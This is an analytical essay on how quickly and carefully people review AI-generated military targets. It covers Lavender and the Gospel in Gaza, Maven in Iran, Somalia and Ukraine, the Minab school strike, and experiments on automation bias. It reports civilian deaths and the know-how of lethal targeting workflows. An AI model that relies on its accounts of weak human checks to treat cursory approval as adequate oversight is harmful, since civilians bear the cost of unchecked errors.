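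Software may have mattered more for how long the bombing could last. In 2014 and 2021, sources told +972 Magazine, the air force ran out of targets of military value after weeks or days of striking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 the prepared target bank also ran low, and two people familiar with the operation said in the NZ Herald article that the army turned to the Gospel to keep up the pace. If they are right, a shortage of approved targets would soon have limited the strikes, and suggesting and approving targets faster removed that limit. This is the best evidence in the Gaza reporting for the critics' claim that more people die when approval gets quicker. It rests on two anonymous accounts and on the plausible assumption that the army would not have found another way to refill the bank.

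Other figures for volume are of limited use. The army's spokesman gave 2,687 targets for the first five days, whereas the air force gave 3,600 for roughly 100 hours. The air force's count may have been made a day later, or the two figures may cover different things. The historian Adam Raz calculated that the army hit roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. That rate would give 2,880 in a day, nearly seven times the average for the first 35 days, so he must be describing short bursts. Kochavi's figure of 100 a day is for targets the division generated, while the army's 15,000 is for targets struck. No published figure gives the number of targets that officers approved or rejected.

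A source who worked in the targeting division said that its staff used a checklist and had no time to "delve deep into the target". A former intelligence officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack but doesn't need to spend long on it. Neither said how long a review took, but their remarks, which +972 Magazine published months before B.'s account, make it more credible that reviews of the Gospel's suggestions were also hurried.

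### How far both accounts can be true

A few weeks after the Lavender report, Elliott tried to reconcile the officers' testimony with the army's denials. His distinction between design and use accounts well for several of the disagreements, such as whether Lavender's entries counted as confirmed targets and whether analysts examined each one independently.

He also shows how the same software could go from legitimate to dangerous if nobody researches the names and buildings it produces. If the army had employed enough analysts to research every one, he writes, the programs might have been a useful place to start, like a specialised search engine.

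But his account of the technology makes the two sides look closer than they are. He supposed that people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and Lavender then finds Palestinians who fit. The lecture slides describe a program that learns the attributes from examples and ranks everyone by their resemblance to known militants. This is harder to reconcile with the army's description of a database that cross-references intelligence. Such a database could hold these scores, so the army's description may be literally true. But the army also says it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and the difference between how a system is designed and how it is used can't explain that conflict. Either the army's claim is wrong, or the officers and Unit 8200's head of data science misdescribed what they worked with.

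Elliott was also uneasy about Fire Factory, a program that the academics Mimran and Dahan had mentioned in the army's defence. It reportedly combines developing a target with choosing how to attack it. Elliott thinks different people should do these jobs, so that those who carry out strikes don't also decide who deserves one. Cox answered that intelligence and operations staff work side by side in any good targeting team, and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Their positions are partly compatible, since people can work side by side and still check each other's work. It is not known how Fire Factory affected that checking in October 2023.

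### What outside bodies have added

In April 2024 a group of UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts and don't speak for the UN as a whole, condemned Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender. They linked it to civilian deaths and possible genocide, according to the OECD's summary, *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). The experts had no access to the programs and made their statement less than two weeks after the Lavender report. Their statement adds weight to the legal concern but no new evidence about how long anyone spent reviewing each name.

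According to the NZ Herald article from the end of 2024, South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague also raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing. An allegation in a lawsuit isn't a finding, and the court could decide the case without establishing what a reviewer did in October 2023.

Human Rights Watch confirmed some of the tools' functions but could not document when and where the army used them, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. RUSI concluded that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. An investigator with that access would learn most from the records of the weeks after the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list. Those records should show each day's threshold, the names that officers rejected, and whether the 20-second review was standard in one room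 or across the army.

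## What is known about approval speed in Iran, Somalia and Ukraine

The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, so outsiders know more about what its users see than about what B. saw in Lavender, but less about how long they look at a target. The best evidence of haste comes from leaks about an unpublished Pentagon investigation into a strike on an Iranian school.

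### From a yellow box to an order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. The resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

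The user works from a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the live feeds and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. The user selects a box, which moves the object into a targeting workflow. The platform then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it has. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them.

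The sequence CSIS describes has no step for vetting or legal review. This is weak evidence that those checks are skipped in war, because a software demonstration may not show the full procedure and a lawyer may have reviewed the file weeks earlier. But the old process had an accidental safeguard, since anyone copying a target from one system into the next had a chance to look at it again.

A yellow box also means only that something in the picture looks like, say, a truck. The user has to find out from other evidence whose truck it is and who is inside.

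That difference may have led to the deaths of two men in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. It draws its account of Maven's role in the attack from Katrina Manson's book.

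If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged who was in it. An accurate detector can therefore add to civilian deaths by giving armed people more things to judge during a raid. The time the commander took to decide about this vehicle is not public.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but was later won over. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. The story appears in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), a summary of a television programme on which Manson argued that the ability to cross-check targets is quietly eroding.

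The targeter's story is the closest American counterpart to B.'s 20 seconds, but it is weaker evidence. B. described his own work and gave a figure, whereas a reporter relayed the targeter's story without a time per click or a count of the targets he wrongly accepted.

It is also unclear what the targeter was accepting, because one task on the platform is confirming the labels that AI puts on images. If he was confirming that a box on an image contained a rocket launcher, he was helping to compile a list, and someone else still had to approve an attack. If he was passing targets on to the guns, his clicks were the target approval.

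Automation bias could explain his change of mind, or he could have checked the first hundred suggestions and found them good. Trusting the software after such checks is reasonable, but that trust may not be justified when the software is used in another country. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's article, Manson reports that the first generation of Maven's models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. The software has improved a great deal since then.

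Low "detection accuracy" could mean that most of the boxes the models drew were wrong, in which case a targeter who accepted them all would pass on many errors. It could also mean that the models missed most of the real vehicles. Then every box he approved could be correct, and the problem would be objects the models had not marked, such as a bus beside the launcher.

### One thousand, five thousand and one thousand again

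According to Manson, the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models (programs that work with text, such as Anthropic's Claude), and 5,000 a day with them. The models let analysts question the system in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the Pentagon's mapping agency told Manson that the models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The two claims match, but both come from Manson's reporting, so one doesn't confirm the other.

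The United States also struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. This count and the earlier figure of 1,000 measure different things, so they don't show that the software found 1,000 targets that day or that people approved one every 86 seconds.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| around 1,000 a day | targets the system could process without language models |
| 5,000 a day | targets the system could process with them |
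| over 1,000 in 24 hours | targets struck on the first day in Iran |
| about 340 a day | average number struck over the first 38 days |

None of these figures is a count of approvals. "Process" could mean anything from sorting a detection to preparing a full file for a commander. If 5,000 complete suggestions a day did reach people, 20 reviewers working ten hours each would have less than two and a half minutes per target, and 100 reviewers would have 12 minutes. But the platform probably never ran at that rate for long. American forces struck just over 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 7 per cent of the 190,000 it would have processed at 5,000 a day. The more likely explanation seems to be that nobody needed the full capacity, though reviewers may have rejected many suggestions.

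The United States had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the number of strikes on the first day doesn't measure approval speed either. If a staff approves ten targets a day for 100 days, the air force can then strike all 1,000 in a single day. Some of the first day's targets, perhaps moving missile launchers, may have been new, and officers would have had to approve those quickly. The number of new targets is not public.

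A target list prepared early, like Israel's target bank, can go out of date, so how recently a target was checked matters more than how long the first check took. Under American doctrine, targets should be checked again before an attack, and for a large assault these checks all come due at the same time, just before it begins.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted 123 children killed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. By any of these counts, it is one of the worst cases of civilian harm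 from an American operation in decades.

The building had once been part of a military compound. A wall later separated it from the rest, and it operated openly as a school. The American record still listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An analyst reportedly made a note about the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the target record.

The databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. CNN's reporter repeated these claims in July 2026 (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

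The Hindustan Times summarises Bloomberg's September report on the Pentagon's own investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also blamed cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. They said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, which those personnel expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

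Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Sources who spoke to the news site Semafor blamed people, not AI. That is compatible with what officials told Bloomberg, because relying on a program for a job it doesn't do is a human mistake.

Staff thought the software would notice an outdated record, but the company says that finding such problems was never its responsibility, which suggests that nobody was checking for them. Talbert's phrase about the AI having already checked describes this well, except that the staff in Minab were apparently reassured by the absence of a warning.

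CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are hard to reconcile, because it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag old intelligence if the databases already contained warnings about it. Perhaps the warnings did not appear on Maven's screen, or the commanders saw them and the staff below did not. One set of sources may also be wrong. The difference matters because it determines whether the fault lies in a commander's choice to override a warning or in a display that never showed it to the analyst.

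### How much of it was haste

The outdated record and the stray note were record-keeping failures that went back years, as a US official conceded to CNN, and they had little to do with speed. A reviewer who spent an extra hour on the same file would still have read about a naval base, much as the CIA went over the same wrong location in three meetings before the Belgrade bombing.

Someone, or some program, had already rightly questioned whether the information was still true, but commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings to save time. Since the school operated openly, a few minutes with a recent satellite image might well have been enough to check. If re-checking took an hour per target, which is a guess, 100 analysts could have gone through 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. The full list was probably longer, but the time needed still looks small compared with the months spent preparing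 it.

Amoroso and colleagues would call this an induced scarcity of time. The United States chose when to open its assault, and a naval base cannot move. Defenders of the decision could answer that a surprise attack works only once, and that every day of waiting gave Iran a chance to hide its launchers and commanders. But planners could have left fixed sites with outdated files for later in the assault.

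It is less clear whether haste contributed to the reliance on Maven. People lean on software more when they are rushed, so the shortened preparation may have made the reliance worse, but staff with plenty of time could have made the same assumption about what the program did. None of the leaks includes a review time for the school, and nobody outside the investigation knows whether the final review took 20 seconds or an hour, or whether commanders approved the target on its own or in a batch.

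On this evidence, Minab supports the people who blame orders more than it supports the critics of software. The rush began with an order, and commanders overrode the warnings. But the hope that a program would catch what people had no time to check is what critics of fast approval fear. The case is also awkward for the militaries' argument that many checks protect against error, since a check existed and apparently worked, but was overridden under pressure. It offers no evidence of a moral buffer, because no public account describes how responsible any of these people felt.

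All of this could change if the Pentagon publishes its findings. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. According to the sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used the information to avoid another mistake.

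In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon formally maintained that the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the vote, so the public knows the findings only through unnamed officials, some of whom may want to blame a contractor or a rival office. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

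A UN-backed fact-finding mission has gone further than the Pentagon has in public, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second February strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the finding is not binding. It also does not depend on whether a program or a person failed to detect that the base had become a school.

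### Before and after Maven in Somalia

To find out whether software makes civilian deaths more common, researchers have to compare many strikes rather than examine single disasters. Airwars, a London monitoring group, tried to do this in a study published jointly with The Intercept, an American news site, in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) starts from Manson's finding that Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces had a base, in December 2017. By then, the United States had spent more than a decade attacking armed groups in Somalia, mainly al-Shabaab.

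Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from 2007 onwards. The study compares the records from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts of strikes and deaths, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
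| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19. One or two unusually deadly strikes could explain those 19. The share of strikes that caused civilian casualties rose from one in seven (about nine strikes) to one in five (a little over 30), a difference small enough to be chance.

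The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be due to chance. It is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up targeting, but it fits other explanations at least as well. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required American forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes without AI.

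Moving approval down the chain of command matters most here because a strike that needs fewer signatures can go ahead sooner, whether a person or a program found the target. The Somali figures may therefore show an effect of faster approval that is unrelated to software. The study contains no review times, so the figures may equally show no such effect.

The study also cannot compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, because the Pentagon rarely says which were which. The military has also kept secret how many strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria. In February 2024, however, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's image recognition had helped to identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one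 civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), he is the first civilian known to have died in strikes that officials acknowledged AI had assisted.

A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the United States loosened its rules in the same way but did not yet use Maven. If deaths rose just as much there, the rules would be the more likely cause. Iraq and Syria can't be used because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia. The comparison would also have to account for changes in the fighting, and for the possibility that local people began to report strikes more often. Airwars counts alleged strikes and minimum deaths, so better reporting alone would raise its figures.

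The Intercept acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Its headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is accurate but suggests that AI caused the increase. The Intercept is more careful and more useful in its subheading, where it says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. When asked, Palantir said its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali record doesn't support that claim, but it doesn't refute it either, since deaths might have risen further without the software.

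The military may have been less careful with Maven in Somalia than elsewhere. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of getting things wrong were lower there. The developers had trained their first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so the very low accuracy figures for new terrain may not apply. But few mistakes will come to light in a place where they carry little risk for the people making them.

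### Hours to minutes in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have reportedly cut some targeting decisions from hours to minutes, with the help of software such as Delta, which puts drone video and reports of enemy positions on a shared map. The time saved may come from passing on coordinates, finding a unit in range and aiming, in which case the officer who approves the target may look at the picture for as long as before. The pressure also differs from that in Gaza or before the assault on Iran, because the enemy imposes much of the deadline. A Russian gun crew can fire and move off within minutes. Many of the targets are soldiers and vehicles near a front line that most civilians have left, so a quick approval there probably puts fewer bystanders at risk than the same approval of a house in a crowded city, though it would be just as dangerous in a frontline town where people have stayed.

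## Whether a short human check catches machine errors

Suppose a program suggests 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. This 10 per cent error rate is based on the one Israeli officers reported for Lavender, and the other figures are invented. A cursory reviewer who rejects 10 per cent of the wrong targets and 1 per cent of the right ones approves 981 targets, of which 90, or 9.2 per cent, are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 70 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones approves 885, of which 30, or 3.4 per cent, are wrong. A person has checked the targets in both cases, but the cursory check barely lowers the error rate.

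The number of targets a reviewer rejects is a poor guide to the share of errors the reviewer catches, which is the measure that matters. Someone who rejected one name in ten at random would turn down 100 targets and still leave about 10 per cent of the rest wrong. So when an army's defenders say that its lawyers sometimes reject proposed targets, outsiders also need to know whether the rejected targets were errors. In catching errors, the careful reviewer also turns down 45 genuine targets, which a commander may not accept.

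Now suppose that the commander lowers the threshold, and the list grows to 2,000 suggestions with 400 wrong.

| | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, cursory review | 90 | 981 | 9.2% |
| Short list, careful review | 30 | 885 | 3.4% |
| Long list, cursory review | 360 | 1,944 | 18.5% |
| Long list, careful review | 120 | 1,640 | 7.3% |

On the long list, even the careful reviewer approves more wrong targets than the cursory one did on the short list. She may also become less careful, because she has half as much time for each name. If the extra work made her as cursory as her colleague, doubling the list would raise her wrong approvals twelvefold, from 30 to 360.

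Whether a reviewer catches 10 per cent of errors or 70 depends on what he can see as well as on how hard he looks:

share of errors caught = share that the available evidence would reveal × share of those that the reviewer notices

Suppose the file contains a sign of the error in 40 of the 100 wrong cases. A hurried reviewer who notices a quarter of these signs catches ten errors. With unlimited time he could catch all 40, but to catch 70 he would need evidence from outside the file, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street.

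### Ten seconds with the evidence on the screen

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's. Participants learned three identifying features, practised with feedback and then had seven or ten seconds to judge each picture. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually offered advice, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

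They did so 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20 per cent of cases. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow a machine than low or high familiarity does.

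But these rates include both people who switched to the right answer and people the advice misled, so they don't measure automation bias directly. Deferring was also quite reasonable for many participants. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the study with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched from their own answer to the AI's in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when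 told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the civilians.

The 92 per cent figure isn't the share of the AI's errors that the cadets caught, because it leaves out cadets who misidentified the aircraft on their own and then saw the AI make the same mistake. They also let the error through, but without switching their answer. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did about as well in the timed rounds, the cadets would have caught about 69 per cent of the AI's errors and the civilians about a third.

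By this rough estimate, the cadets did nearly as well as the careful reviewer in the invented example, though they had at most ten seconds to identify each aircraft. So a short review can work when the person knows what to look for and can see the evidence or, like Vreeland at the adobe house, remember it.

Kahn and colleagues think the difference between the cadets and the civilians may come from West Point's teaching about AI and its limits. That is possible, and the difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI tools, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Randomly assigning some cadets to the training would be a better test of its effect.

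Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, meaning undue distrust of a machine. The figure is probably inflated, because their total of 516 cadet rounds is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct. Cadets in those rounds had no reason to switch, but would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

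### Unlimited time and nothing left to check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a much gloomier result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that claimed to analyse such images agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the game seriously.

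When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 students in the laboratory reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67.3 per cent of the time. In these cases, the students' decision to fire or hold back went against their first identification 61.9 per cent of the time, and the online participants' decision did so 66.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent among the students and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online, where it was worse than guessing. A machine that gave its answer in a text box changed people's minds almost as often, so the robot's human manner made little difference.

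Haste doesn't explain this, because people could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked. But the symbol was no longer visible, so looking longer could not help. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and they didn't know that the robot was guessing. Many people in that position would sensibly defer to a partner that seemed competent. So the experiment is better evidence of how people behave when they have no other information than of how they treat evidence against the machine. A reviewer who has only a name and a score is in a similar position.

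When the robot happened to agree, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident in it, although they had learned nothing. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring for target approval, because a target list consists almost entirely of advice to strike.

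Looking longer at the same flawed record, such as the file on the school in Minab, can fail for the same reason as looking longer at the photograph. Better presentation may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. With a long log of those steps, participants missed small errors that mattered. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An officer with a well-designed screen could therefore check a target quickly and believe he had checked it thoroughly.

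### What a timer does

Researchers can only tell whether haste itself weakens checking if they leave all the evidence on the screen and change only the time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using a game in which people worked through a set of rules to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants saw a clock with a recommendation to finish each case within a minute.

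When the AI's advice appeared together with the puzzle, people copied poor advice 41 per cent of the time without a clock and 59 per cent of the time with one. On the list of 1,000 suggestions, those rates would mean approving 41 wrong targets without the clock and 59 with it. The clock also cut their average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. Other participants had to answer before they saw the advice. They copied poor advice 36 per cent of the time without the clock and 44 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

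Armed forces could cite the same experiment in their favour. Rushed participants scored 51 per cent without AI and 74 per cent with its advice, close to the 77 per cent scored by people who had the advice and no time limit. A fallible program can therefore greatly help someone who has to hurry anyway. However, the AI alone would have scored 70 per cent, so the hurried human check added only about four points.

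Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who copied the AI's poor advice more often and those who copied it less. Under time pressure, only the less compliant half clearly scored higher than the AI alone. People's tendency to copy in the first ten minutes also predicted their behavior in the next ten. An army could use this kind of test to choose its reviewers, instead of assuming that all officers catch errors equally well.

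An earlier experiment by the same team found no clear effect on copying. In it, 159 people alternated between working with and without the clock, and copying rose only from 51 to 56 per cent. One reason may be that people kept working faster after the clock was removed. Officers who learn to review targets in seconds during a crisis may also continue at that pace when they no longer need to.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study with 28 participants, measured how far people moved towards an AI's answer. Average reliance on the AI rose modestly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. People with more clinical experience relied on it less, so experience seems to offer some protection. The measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

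Swaroop and colleagues, however, describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which deals with medical emergencies, suggests that results may be mixed because people in a hurry stick to whichever answer came first. Time pressure would then make people rely more on the machine if they saw its answer first, and less if they had already given their own.

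A target-recommendation system normally shows its suggestion first, so if this explanation is right, rushed users would be more likely to accept it. The finding also supports Talbert's proposal that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score. That would take longer, and the file would need to contain enough information for reviewers to form a judgment.

Knowing that lives are at stake may not make reviewers better at catching machine errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated for longer when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, though that difference was not statistically significant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy made them more willing to admit ignorance but barely reduced the AI's influence. In an experiment with 853 people, those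 who received AI advice and had no money at stake said "I don't know" only about 1 per cent of the time. About 7 per cent of their answers were correct, against 27 per cent without advice. This matters for target approval because when a file contains little evidence, the right answer is often "I can't tell from this", and a reviewer has to be willing to give it.

### When a confidence score helps

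A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that nine in ten suggestions with a score of 90 are correct. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 suggestions have low scores, and that these contain 60 of the 100 errors. A reviewer has time to check only 200 suggestions carefully. If she checks the low-scoring ones, catches 70 per cent of their errors and approves the other 800 unread, 6.1 per cent of the approved targets are wrong. If the scores had nothing to do with accuracy, the low-scoring group would contain only 20 errors, and the same check would leave 8.8 per cent wrong.

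Calibration is of little use to a reviewer who has no independent information, because all she can do with a low score is reject the suggestion. Rejecting all 200 would leave 5 per cent of the remainder wrong, but a commander could get the same result without her by raising the threshold. A reviewer adds something when she has information the program lacks, such as who has been using a phone since its owner moved away.

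*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tests two separate hypotheses, that a score makes people trust the machine more when the machine is more certain, and that it makes their final decisions more accurate. The first effect doesn't guarantee the second. A reviewer could follow high scores and doubt low ones, as the designers hoped, and still be unable to tell which of the low-scoring men are civilians.

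Some experiments found that confidence scores mainly shift people from one kind of mistake to another. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often but also ignored more good advice. When the person and the AI were both confident in the wrong way, correct final decisions were extremely rare. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), scores that made the AI look less certain than it should have been led people to disregard correct advice, which reduced how much the AI improved their accuracy.

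The dangerous error in targeting is a false positive with a high confidence score. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared people who saw only the AI's confidence with people who also saw an estimate of their own likelihood of being right. When the AI was confident and wrong, the first group did clearly worse. Such an estimate is hard to produce for a targeting officer because it requires a record of past cases in which someone eventually learned the correct answer.

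### Errors that seldom appear

A target reviewer is looking for wrong names, which are uncommon on a good list. Research on airport security and cancer screening suggests that this rarity makes them harder to spot. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of luggage for weapons. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the weapons when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when one bag in a hundred did. Professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, also miss more when what they are looking for is rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

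Part of the reason is habit. After enough empty bags, people start to press "nothing there" too early, which is how *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains some of the misses. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most of the misses at 10 per cent, which is also the share of wrong names on the imaginary list, to mind wandering.

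Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The Israeli officer B. kept his checks to 20 seconds because Lavender seemed accurate.

Better software can therefore weaken the human check. In an invented example, a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 suggestions and reviewers catch 70 per cent of them, so the army approves 30 wrong targets. If a better version makes 50 errors but reviewers relax and catch only 40 per cent, the army still approves 30. An army could still well gain from better software even if its reviewers paid less attention. With ten errors in 1,000 suggestions, it would approve at most ten wrong targets even if the reviewers caught none.

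Slowing people down does not reliably stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to improve detection, including by forcing people to respond more slowly and by having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which the target was common and telling people whether they had been right. This also made people raise more false alarms.

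An army could copy this by seeding the queue with files it knows are wrong and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. A false alarm would then be a genuine target that a reviewer rejected, which would harm the army rather than civilians. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Planted files may be more useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch than for helping them catch more.

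### Distrust, and a machine that helped

People can also misuse a machine's output by trusting it too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. If reviewers overrule machines more often, they will sometimes overrule a correct warning.

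People are sceptical of machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often questioned whether a machine understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and nobody described following the robot blindly. These comments are weak evidence of how much the advice influenced participants, since few people would admit to obeying a robot without thinking. People may also reject a computer's advice on whether a death is justified but still trust its identification of a man as a fighter, which is the more relevant judgment here.

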